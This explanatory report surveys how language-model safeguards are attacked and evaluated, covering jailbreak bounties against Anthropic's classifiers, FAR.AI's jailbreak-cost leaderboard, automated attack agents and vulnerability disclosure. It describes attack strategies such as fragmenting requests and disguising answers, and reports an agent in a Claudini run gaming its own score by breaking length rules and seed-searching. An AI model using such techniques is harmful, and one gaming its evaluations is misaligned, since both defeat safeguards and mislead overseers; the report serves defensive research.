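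Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to meet that standard, but the team traced the result to a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a response.

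The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version raised the share of real traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the prototype was the system that had withstood the 3,000 hours of testing, so the paper's best-known results for robustness describe a different system from its best-known results for refusals and computation.

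Testers later broke the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks scattered a request among harmless-looking fragments and others had the model disguise its answer, so the classifiers on both sides of the conversation missed the harmful content. These attacks can also make the model less capable. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The drop varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

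Anthropic first replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but took 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, the team added a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already produces while writing. In an example based on a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

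In the final system, the probe watches every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The two scores are then combined:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to test each stage of this work, now by trying to get answers to eight questions. A break was "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

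| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The gain in efficiency is clear, but the gain in robustness rests on small numbers. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems were also tested on different Claude models, with different questions and prizes. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their retuned version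 of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but expert testers working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Reported testing of the final system totalled 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk break took 30 hours to find.

Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, but Anthropic's classifiers held up well. These classifiers are much larger models than most of those filters, read the answer as well as the prompt, and cover a narrow subject. The attackers also faced different tasks. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds if one injection triggers one wrong action, while Anthropic's testers needed a single method that drew detailed answers to nearly all of a set of questions. Anthropic chose this standard because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps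 to build a weapon, but a system can meet it and still leak individual answers.

### A price for each model

In mid-2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, compared the safeguards of several companies under the same conditions. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They made 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. They tried all 1,500 combinations on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

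Testing 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team used three rounds for each model and area:

1. Try the combination on eight requests, and continue if at least half succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, with the same threshold.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the area, and count it as a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeed.

Automated judges scored the answers. On a sample of 600, they marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the success counts are more likely too low than too high.

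| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the lowest estimated price was $24, for a jailbreak that made Grok 4.5 help with cyberattacks. In its simplest form, the estimate divides the cost of testing one combination by the share of combinations that work. If 63 in 1,000 work, an attacker needs about 16 tries on average, and if 18 in 1,000 work, about 56. Timm and colleagues also correct for near-duplicate combinations.

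The data behind the $14,000 figure put a lower bound on the price but no upper bound. When 1,000 random tries all fail, the true share of working combinations could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, or it could be zero.

These prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the cost of a real attack. They also depend heavily on skill. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues checked only whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether the instructions would work.

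The biggest limitation is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to the target's replies because these need too many queries to run at this scale, although they can be especially effective against well-defended models. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. A high price on this leaderboard is therefore only modest evidence of good safeguards, although a low price is strong evidence of weak ones.

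### Breaks the leaderboard missed

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published an automated way to refine jailbreaks using only a closed system's replies. In April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months later and found none in 1,500 combinations. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, but a static test could also have missed what an adaptive attacker found.

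Claude Fable 5 has a similar history. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that the UK institute jailbroke single exchanges with the model within hours and extended the attack to long agent tasks within days. The US government also restricted the model over a cybersecurity jailbreak. FAR.AI tested it in mid-July, two weeks after it became available worldwide again. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the jailbreak had been fixed by then. FAR.AI therefore got its clean result on a system that Anthropic had just had reason to repair.

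The ranking has some independent support. The security company F5, in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), also put Fable 5 at the top of its security leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Rankings can change quickly, though. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 in third place, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. That fits FAR.AI's argument that the weaker companies could close most of the gap with methods their competitors already use. However, F5 runs its own tests, and its scores can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices.

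Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt on the newest models gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the estimates were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon for an even chance of at least one success. These figures show that even the best safeguards sometimes fail, but they do not contradict FAR.AI's zeros for the previous generation of OpenAI's models, because one success is far less than a universal jailbreak.

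### Have defenders gained?

The answer depends on what "robust" means. Nasr and colleagues treat robustness as a yes-or-no property, so a defence that only slows attackers down does not count. FAR.AI measures it by the resources an attack requires, so a defence that increases them a hundredfold has achieved something even if it can still fail.

In the human competition, 11.1% of people's attempts on one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON failed by the first standard because people still got through, but by the second it helped considerably, making success about 28 times rarer. Companies have reason to care about that reduction, because every failed attempt gives them another chance to notice the attacker and close the account. FAR.AI describes a race over whether the attacker first finds a way in, gives up or is caught.

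But the effort needed to break a defence depends on the kind of attacker. The same defence made little difference against the automated search. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to 20, counting only the tasks on which the search succeeded. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, MELON made no clear difference to human attackers either. The competition figures are also noisy, since they mix experts with beginners and include people who submitted the same thing repeatedly.

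Attackers also do not pay the full price for each misuse, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can use it for many requests and share it until the company blocks it. They can also choose which model to attack. If several models are capable enough for the purpose, raising the cost of jailbreaking one to $14,000 achieves little while another can be jailbroken for $58.

With those reservations, defenders have gained ground on the best-protected commercial models. In Anthropic's tests, finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question took an average of 27 hours against the older classifiers and 100 hours against the exchange classifier. Nobody found one for the final system in 1,736 hours. Gleave, who has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The UK institute's results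 are a reason for caution, because its specialists needed only hours to break other models released later that spring. No one has yet published a test in which the same skilled adaptive attackers, with the same tools and time, face successive generations of safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether the defences were better or the attackers less capable.

The gain also does not extend to models that anyone can download, because the person running such a model can leave out the classifiers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index covering 56 models, tests open models without classifiers to reproduce what a motivated attacker would face.

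## What keeps the race going?

Carlini and Wagner published advice on testing defences in 2017. Eight years later, twelve defences for language models failed in much the same way as the image defences had, so knowing how to test defences well has not been enough to end the cycle. Part of the reason is the order in which attackers and defenders move, and a small game shows how much that order matters.

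### Who moves second

Suppose that there are only two attacks and two defences. The table shows how often each attack succeeds.

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Attack 2 | 10% | 90% |

If the attacker commits first and picks attack 1, the defender answers with defence 2 and the attack succeeds 10% of the time. Attack 2 does no better, because the defender then picks defence 1. A static evaluation follows this order, since the attacks are already in the literature when the designer starts work.

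Now let the defender commit first, as a company does when it releases a product. The attacker studies the defence, picks the attack that suits it and succeeds 90% of the time. The table is the same as before, so the order of moves alone makes a difference of 80 percentage points. In symbols,

attacker first: max over attacks of [ min over defences of success ] = 10%

defender first: min over defences of [ max over attacks of success ] = 90%.

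If both sides choose their best option, the defender's accuracy is at least as high when it moves last as when it moves first. The difference is small when a single defence does well against every attack. Adversarial training comes close to that for small changes to images, where stronger attacks lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

If neither side sees the other's choice, each does best to choose by coin toss. If the defender picks defence 1 with probability q, attack 1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8q and attack 2 with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. At q = 0.5, both attacks succeed 50% of the time. At q = 0.6, the attacker could switch to attack 1 and succeed 58% of the time, so the defender does best not to favour either defence.

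A company that keeps its safeguards secret is in effect hoping to hold the attacker to a 50% success rate, but this works only if the attacker has a single try. If the defence stays the same, an attacker who tries attack 1 and then attack 2 succeeds at least once 91% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.9, if the tries are independent). If the company tosses the coin again before each try, at least one of two tries succeeds 75% of the time.

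Companies can also change a defence after someone breaks it. Suppose the attacker needs a days to find a working attack after each change, and the defender needs d days to notice the attack and repair the defence. Success stays at 10% for a days and then at 90% for d days, so the long-run average, in per cent, is

(10a + 90d) / (a + d).

With a = 30 and d = 10, the average is 30%. If the attacker needs only 3 days, it rises to about 72%. Being able to update therefore does little for a defender unless they are quick compared with the attacker.

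The formula assumes that the defender always has a new defence to switch to. With only the two defences in the table, the defender soon has to return to defence 1. The attacker already has attack 1 ready, so the attack success rate goes back to 90%. SABRE, the noise filter from 2024, was in a similar position. A corrected version came out on 27 May, and Carlini broke it the same day. A fourth version followed on 4 June, and he broke that too. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot update those copies at all.

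### What conferences reward

The game explains why a static test makes a defence look stronger than it is, but not why designers keep running weak tests or why reviewers accept them. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, blamed much of this on how conferences choose papers. He wrote the essay just after he and three colleagues had broken thirteen defences. He had expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved, but he ended without an answer. Most designers were now trying to break their own defences, but not well enough.

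Carlini didn't think that anyone set out to run a bad test, but designers had little reason to attack their own defences hard. Strong attacks take time to develop, and nobody insisted on them. A designer who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it will also struggle to publish the work, because conferences rarely accept negative results.

Outsiders get little credit for breaking a defence either. *AutoAdvExBench* notes that researchers usually don't count breaking one defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a critique that has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples it criticises.

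Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to review and publish refutations alongside ordinary papers. Researchers could submit critiques of other people's work or their own, and the criticised authors could take part in the review. Designers would at least have somewhere to report that their own defence had been broken. NeurIPS took a milder step in 2026. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, previously a separate venue, will become an official track as an experiment. But reproduction is a poor check on a defence, because anyone who reruns a weak attack will get the same inflated score. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly avoided the word "reproducibility" because the interpretation of a reproducible result can still be misleading.

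Expert reviewers were scarce in 2020. Carlini estimated that each of the three leading machine-learning conferences received 50 to 100 defence papers a year, and that by chance a few would go to reviewers who could not judge the evaluation. If each of 75 papers has a 2% chance of getting only such reviewers, there is a 78% chance that at least one does. The shortage has probably worsened. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, ten times as many as it received less than a decade earlier, and the number of qualified reviewers has grown far more slowly.

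IEEE S&P, a top security conference, accepted two defence papers with bad evaluations, AI-Guardian for 2023 and SABRE for 2024. The AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time with a perturbation budget of 2.0. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that budget can replace the picture with any other. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, lists this among several signs of a bad evaluation that reviewers could have spotted with a published checklist. He chose the paper partly because it was "obviously insecure", so these cases don't show how often bad evaluations are accepted.

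Carlini also complained in 2020 that defences kept failing in the same way. Many papers argued at length that their defences did more than disable the attacker's gradient, and in every case that was all the defence did. SABRE repeated the pattern. Its designers compared it with ME-Net, a similar defence that attackers had broken within two months of its publication. The designers knew about the break, but their paper didn't mention it and they didn't try the attack that had worked. When Carlini objected to the comparison, they replied that they had used ME-Net only as a benchmark and had never presented it as secure.

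Carlini's claim that reviewers reject modest papers has the least evidence behind it. He wrote that a defence had to claim success under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that good papers with narrower claims were turned down. He gave no figures, and in 2024 he was still saying that reviewers are drawn to bold claims. AI-Guardian, which claimed 98% robustness, fits that pattern. But a leading conference published randomised smoothing in 2019, even though its guarantee covers only small changes under one measure of distance.

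Shared benchmarks also avoid the incentive problem, because the designer of a defence no longer chooses the attack. This has largely worked for one family of image defences, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack and RobustBench as the standard. For language models, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents JailbreakBench, which accepts any kind of attack, including adaptive ones, compares attacks using the same measures, and archives the prompts so that others can repeat the test. The archive makes results comparable, but testing a defence only against archived prompts is still a static evaluation.

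### Are the problems getting harder?

Rando and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than reviewing, and that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their 2025 paper was first titled "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". The version published at a conference in 2026, which examines six problems, has a blunter title, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

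With jailbreaks, the attacker's changes have no agreed limit, and a person or model has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues add that this judging can make a defence look better than it is. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge, both will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the measured success rate of attacks can drop to almost zero while some still succeed. Researchers also haven't settled what counts as an attack. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful text has made it produce harmful output but has learned nothing new.

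Some researchers try to build open models that nobody can fine-tune for harmful uses. Here the attacker can change the model as well as the input. Such an attacker would have made no sense in the contest over image classifiers, because anyone allowed to retrain a classifier could make it inaccurate. To test these open models, an evaluator needs a useful gradient over the parameters, which often outnumber the values in an input by a thousand to one. The evaluator also has many more settings to get wrong.

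Attackers used to poison a model by slipping marked images into its training data, so that it would later give a chosen label to anything with the same mark. An attacker who poisons a language model may instead want it to spread misinformation, a goal that is harder to specify and measure. Developers also train these models in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite the effect of the poisoning. A careful experiment needs a second model trained on clean data for comparison, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

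Prompt injection has clearer goals, such as sending an e-mail the user did not ask for. But to check whether an attack worked, researchers need a realistic set of tools and accounts, which is expensive to build. They often can't see what the agent did between reading the injected text and acting, so they have little to guide the next attempt. Companies also keep changing their products, sometimes without notice, so a result from one month may not hold in the next.

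In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. That question had a definite answer when the data was a collection of separate photographs. It is less clear for a language model, which may be able to recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and Wikipedia without having been trained on the book. A fair test also needs texts the model has not seen but which resemble its training data. Developers seldom publish that data, so some researchers collect newer texts instead. Newer texts differ from older ones in other ways, and this has made the results misleading.

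Unlearning once meant removing a single data point so that the model became indistinguishable from one that had never seen it, and researchers found exact methods for doing this. Developers now want to remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as bioweapons, without removing what it knows about related subjects, such as ordinary biology. This is difficult because the subjects overlap, and a model that no longer answers questions on a subject may still contain the knowledge.

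The case is stronger for some of these problems than for others. Rando and colleagues identify seven kinds of difficulty and find all seven in poisoning but only three in membership inference.

Rando and colleagues also discuss objections, including the possibility that the work only looks harder because researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one. They respond by separating two aims. They argue that a paper exposing a danger in a real product can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. For researchers who want scientific understanding, they advise narrow problems with exact rules, because those who cannot solve a well-defined problem have little hope with a vague one. This advice is in tension with Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 complaint that the field had spent years on toy games, and it will help security only if researchers choose better toy problems.

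A company might also say that it needs only a low failure rate, not a perfect model, and that several layers of safeguards can achieve that. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users, but worry that the systems' complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them rigorously.

The newest models seem harder to attack. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) reports that four well-protected models, including GPT-6 Astra, resisted every automated attack that didn't require first training an attacker model. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, found that attacks adapted by hand succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It concludes that attack development "currently lags behind defense development".

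That conclusion goes too far, because low success rates can also come from weak attacks. GPT-5 Mini also looked safe in the static tests that Nasr and colleagues ran on a different benchmark, but not against their adaptive search. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that models may have become safer against the average attack, but that protection against the worst attack has barely improved.

Even so, the title's "not making any progress" is too strong. Skilled, paid testers needed many more hours to get past Anthropic's later classifiers than its earlier ones. This is progress against determined attackers, though in a narrow subject and on a system that outsiders cannot inspect. The title is much more accurate about published defences that anyone can download and test.

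### What automation does to the cost of an attack

In most of computer security, people devise the best attacks. Programs help them, but replace them only when the attack is a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers were an exception, because gradient methods that needed little computing power broke defences far better than any person could. Gradient methods lose that advantage against language models, so a good test again needs experts, who are expensive. The question is whether language models can now do the experts' work.

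AI-Guardian was the target in an early trial of using a language model to write attack code. The defence lays a secret pattern over each image before classifying it, then undoes a secret shuffling of the labels. An attacker may study the underlying network but is not supposed to learn the secrets. Carlini planned an attack that recovers them by querying the system, and had GPT-4 write all of the code. The attack worked on each of 100 test models. On the designers' own model for handwritten digits, it cut robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%, and the designers acknowledged that the defence was broken.

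Carlini was certain he could have written the code faster himself. GPT-4 almost never made mistakes in routine code, but it got complicated parts wrong, repeated errors he had already corrected, and never responded to an unclear instruction with a question. The bad ideas were Carlini's own. So in 2023 a model could write the code in place of a programmer, but the work still required an expert.

*AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack on a defence. The team searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large research archive over ten years and found 51 working implementations of real defences. They added 24 exercise-style versions of known defences, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and breaks the defence if it cuts the defended model's accuracy to below half its accuracy on unaltered images.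 The lower two rows come from the paper's July 2025 version.

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Models' success on tidy exercises poorly predicted their success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

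The agents failed mostly at ordinary programming. Out of 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and made a many-step attack work on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had tried any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version did not have. Coding agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so these scores are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

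Attempts were already cheap, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fees coming to $0.51 per defence, or roughly $4 for each real defence it broke, excluding the graphics processor. Carlini estimated that a human expert usually spends a few hours on a defence. Experts break far more defences, but an attacker who doesn't care which one they break can run the agent on all of them.

*Claudini* (2026) had agents invent attack methods instead of applying known ones. The agent starts with 33 published methods for attacking open language models, along with their scores. It writes a new method, tests it within a fixed computing budget, studies the result and tries again, about 100 times. One target was an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 dangerous requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method got 19 past the filter and the best new one got 32.

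Other methods came from runs in which the agents attacked three small, unrelated models by trying to make them print random strings. The best of these methods then succeeded every time against the larger version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. The best older automated method, after careful tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. The test was easy in that the attack only had to make the model print a single harmless word.

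Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning old methods, and new ideas were rare. Agents that started with only one published method did much worse. All the attacks need white-box access, so they threaten open models more directly than commercial ones. *Claudini* is still evidence that strong attacks on language models don't have to come from people.

A large supply of published attacks is thus valuable to an agent, and *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made that supply easier to use. Its system turns a paper about a jailbreak into a reusable package that a language model can use to write tests for new requests. Building a package took about 33,000 tokens per paper. An earlier system that writes a full program for each attack needed an average of 3.86 million tokens, though its programs do more than the packages and the two teams used different papers.

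The saving is smaller than it looks, because writing a single test case from a package took another 70,000 tokens on average. Testing 100 requests would use about 7 million tokens, and the package would account for less than half a per cent of them.

Wu and colleagues ran 30 packages against three models. A classifier counted the attacks as successful 90.56% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31.25% on GPT-5.5 and 11.44% on Claude Opus 4.8. For six of the methods, they compared their success rates with those in the original papers. The averages were nearly identical, at 72.65% and 72.86%, but individual methods ranged from 34 points lower than the original to 37.5 points higher. The averages therefore agree partly by luck, and a single converted attack may be much weaker or stronger than the original.

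### A cheaper honest test?

Defenders can run all of these tools too. *Claudini* argues that surviving an attack by research agents should be the minimum for any claim of robustness. This is a good argument when the defence fails, because a working attack proves the defence is vulnerable no matter who or what found it. A designer can get that proof within days and before publication, when it is most useful.

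A failed attack shows much less about a defence than a successful one does. In mid-2025 even the strongest combination of agents failed on 63% of the real defences in *AutoAdvExBench*, yet human experts have broken most defences of this kind. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports that an automated adaptive attack called AutoDojo, tried on one model, did hardly better than the benchmark's original attacks. The paper leaves AutoDojo out of its reported tests because it added so little pressure, and says that stronger attacks would be needed in that setting. This was candid, since the same failure could have been reported as evidence of robustness.

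When an agent fails to break a defence, the defence may be robust or the agent may be weak. Designers can tell these cases apart by planting adversarial examples in a copy of the defence, as Zhang and colleagues did with *Ensemble everything everywhere*. If the agent misses the planted examples, its failure on the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

Agents can also cheat. In one *Claudini* run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it began using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. Its reported score improved, but the attacks were no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that solved the practice task without producing a better method. A designer who trusted the agent's own score would have misjudged the attack, so the final check has to use new requests and a separate program.

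Cheap tests don't remove the incentive Carlini described, either. A designer who runs the agent can choose an old model, stop early and report that the attack failed. A conference could avoid this by attacking every submitted defence itself, with the same agent and budget. At the highest price in *AutoAdvExBench*, $3.74 per defence, the model fees for 100 submissions would be $374. Getting the code to run would be harder. Of the 211 suitable papers with public code, the benchmark's team could reproduce only 46.

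For companies, the effect depends on which side automation speeds up more. In the example with a = 30 and d = 10, attacks succeed 30% of the time on average. If automation makes both sides ten times faster, the average stays at 30%. If it helps only the attacker, the average rises to 72%, and if it helps only the defender, it falls to 13%. Agents have been shown to be good at finding attacks. A defender also has to notice an attack in real traffic, repair the safeguard and make sure that it doesn't block ordinary users. None of these experiments measured how much agents speed up that work.

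A better test also does not supply a better defence. In the two-by-two game, a designer who tried both attacks before publishing would learn that each defence lets 90% of attacks through, but would still have only those two defences to choose from.

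## How are software flaws disclosed, and what is different about a model?

After someone finds a working attack, the developer has to confirm it and respond, and other people eventually need to know about it too. Security researchers already have a routine for flaws in ordinary software, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets a limited time to fix it, and the details then become public.

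### Between silence and full disclosure

The routine is a compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing everything at once, which is known as full disclosure. Secrecy leaves users unaware that they are at risk and gives the vendor little reason to fix the flaw quickly. Full disclosure puts pressure on the vendor but also reveals the flaw to attackers.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures between people who find software flaws and vendors since 1988. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that it would make reported vulnerabilities public after 45 days, with or without a patch. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still hold back exploits (working examples of an attack).

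CERT/CC still uses the 45-day limit. It argues in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues that keeping unfixed flaws secret doesn't work, because people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

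### The steps in order

The details vary, but a typical case handled through CERT/CC goes like this:

1. **Report.** The finder tells the vendor privately, or asks a coordinator to do so.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The recipient confirms that it has the report and decides whether to take the case. CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time.
3. **Reproduction.** The recipient checks that the flaw is real, usually by following the finder's steps.
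4. **Embargo.** The parties settle on a publication date and keep the details private until then.
5. **Fix.** The vendor writes and tests a patch. If possible, it also goes privately to "downstream" vendors, which build the faulty software into their own products.
6. **Advisory.** The vendor, the finder or the coordinator publishes a description of the flaw and how to fix it, with an identifier and usually a severity score.

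A coordinator such as CERT/CC is most useful when the finder can't reach the vendor or when many vendors are affected. CERT/CC tracks down the right people, checks the report, negotiates the publication date and circulates a draft advisory a week or two beforehand. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors and then publishes anyway. It can't stop the finder, who may publish at any time.

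Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has long given vendors more time but allowed fewer exceptions. From 2021 it gave them 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product was affected, though not how. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often sat unused because companies further down the supply chain didn't know it was coming.

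Project Zero tightened its rules on 13 November 2026 and now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The limit drops to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the change to language models. They help attackers find the same flaws sooner and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days no longer protected anyone. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

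Vendors had warned that cutting Project Zero's disclosure deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that engineers might put the team's reports ahead of more serious ones. The team therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. The team has made only five exceptions in 12 years.

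CERT/CC adjusts its disclosure timing when a threat is especially serious or trivial. Silvanovich argues against using severity to set the timing, because a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

### Identifiers and scores

The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public catalogue that dates from 1999. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability gets a CVE ID, such as CVE-2019-20634, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the IDs for their own products. The catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, and a forecast in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) puts the 2026 total at 70,135.

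The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and runs from 0 to 10. It combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much damage follows. The damage can be to confidentiality (the attacker reads secret data), integrity (the attacker alters data) or availability (the system stops working). Later versions are more elaborate, but version 2 shows the idea:

impact = 10.41 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

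exploitability = 20 × access route × complexity × authentication

score = 1.176 × (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5).

C, I and A stand for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.275 for a partial loss and 0.66 for a complete one. If anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw easily without logging in, its exploitability is 20 × 1 × 0.71 × 0.704 ≈ 10. Such a flaw scores 10.0 if all three losses are complete, and 5.0 if it causes only a partial loss of integrity. If there is no loss of any kind, the rules set the score to 0.

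Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. It has not exposed anyone's files or altered any records, and it is still running normally. On a strict reading of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all 0, so the severity score is also 0. For this reason, several groups have proposed separate severity scales for jailbreaks.

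### A flaw with no vendor

CERT/CC tried to fit adversarial examples into this system in March 2020, when it published a vulnerability note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. CERT/CC called the problem a vulnerability "in the algorithm". Anyone who can influence a classifier's inputs can make it give a wrong answer. In the cases known then, this took anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. In one example, stickers on a closed road course made a Tesla change lanes.

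Most of the fields in the note were empty. CERT/CC had notified no vendors. It knew of no specific practical solution, but advised adversarial training, testing against known attacks, and safeguards around the model. The severity score was 0 only because nobody had filled in its components. CERT/CC said the impact depends on what the classifier is used for.

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017, since updated online) describes the difficulty of deciding whom to tell about a flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent. The people who devised gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not fix any deployed system. Companies that use these classifiers could act, but outsiders often cannot tell which products contain one. The guide concludes that the usual approach to disclosure, in which the vendor is best placed to fix a problem, may not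 suit some AI flaws.

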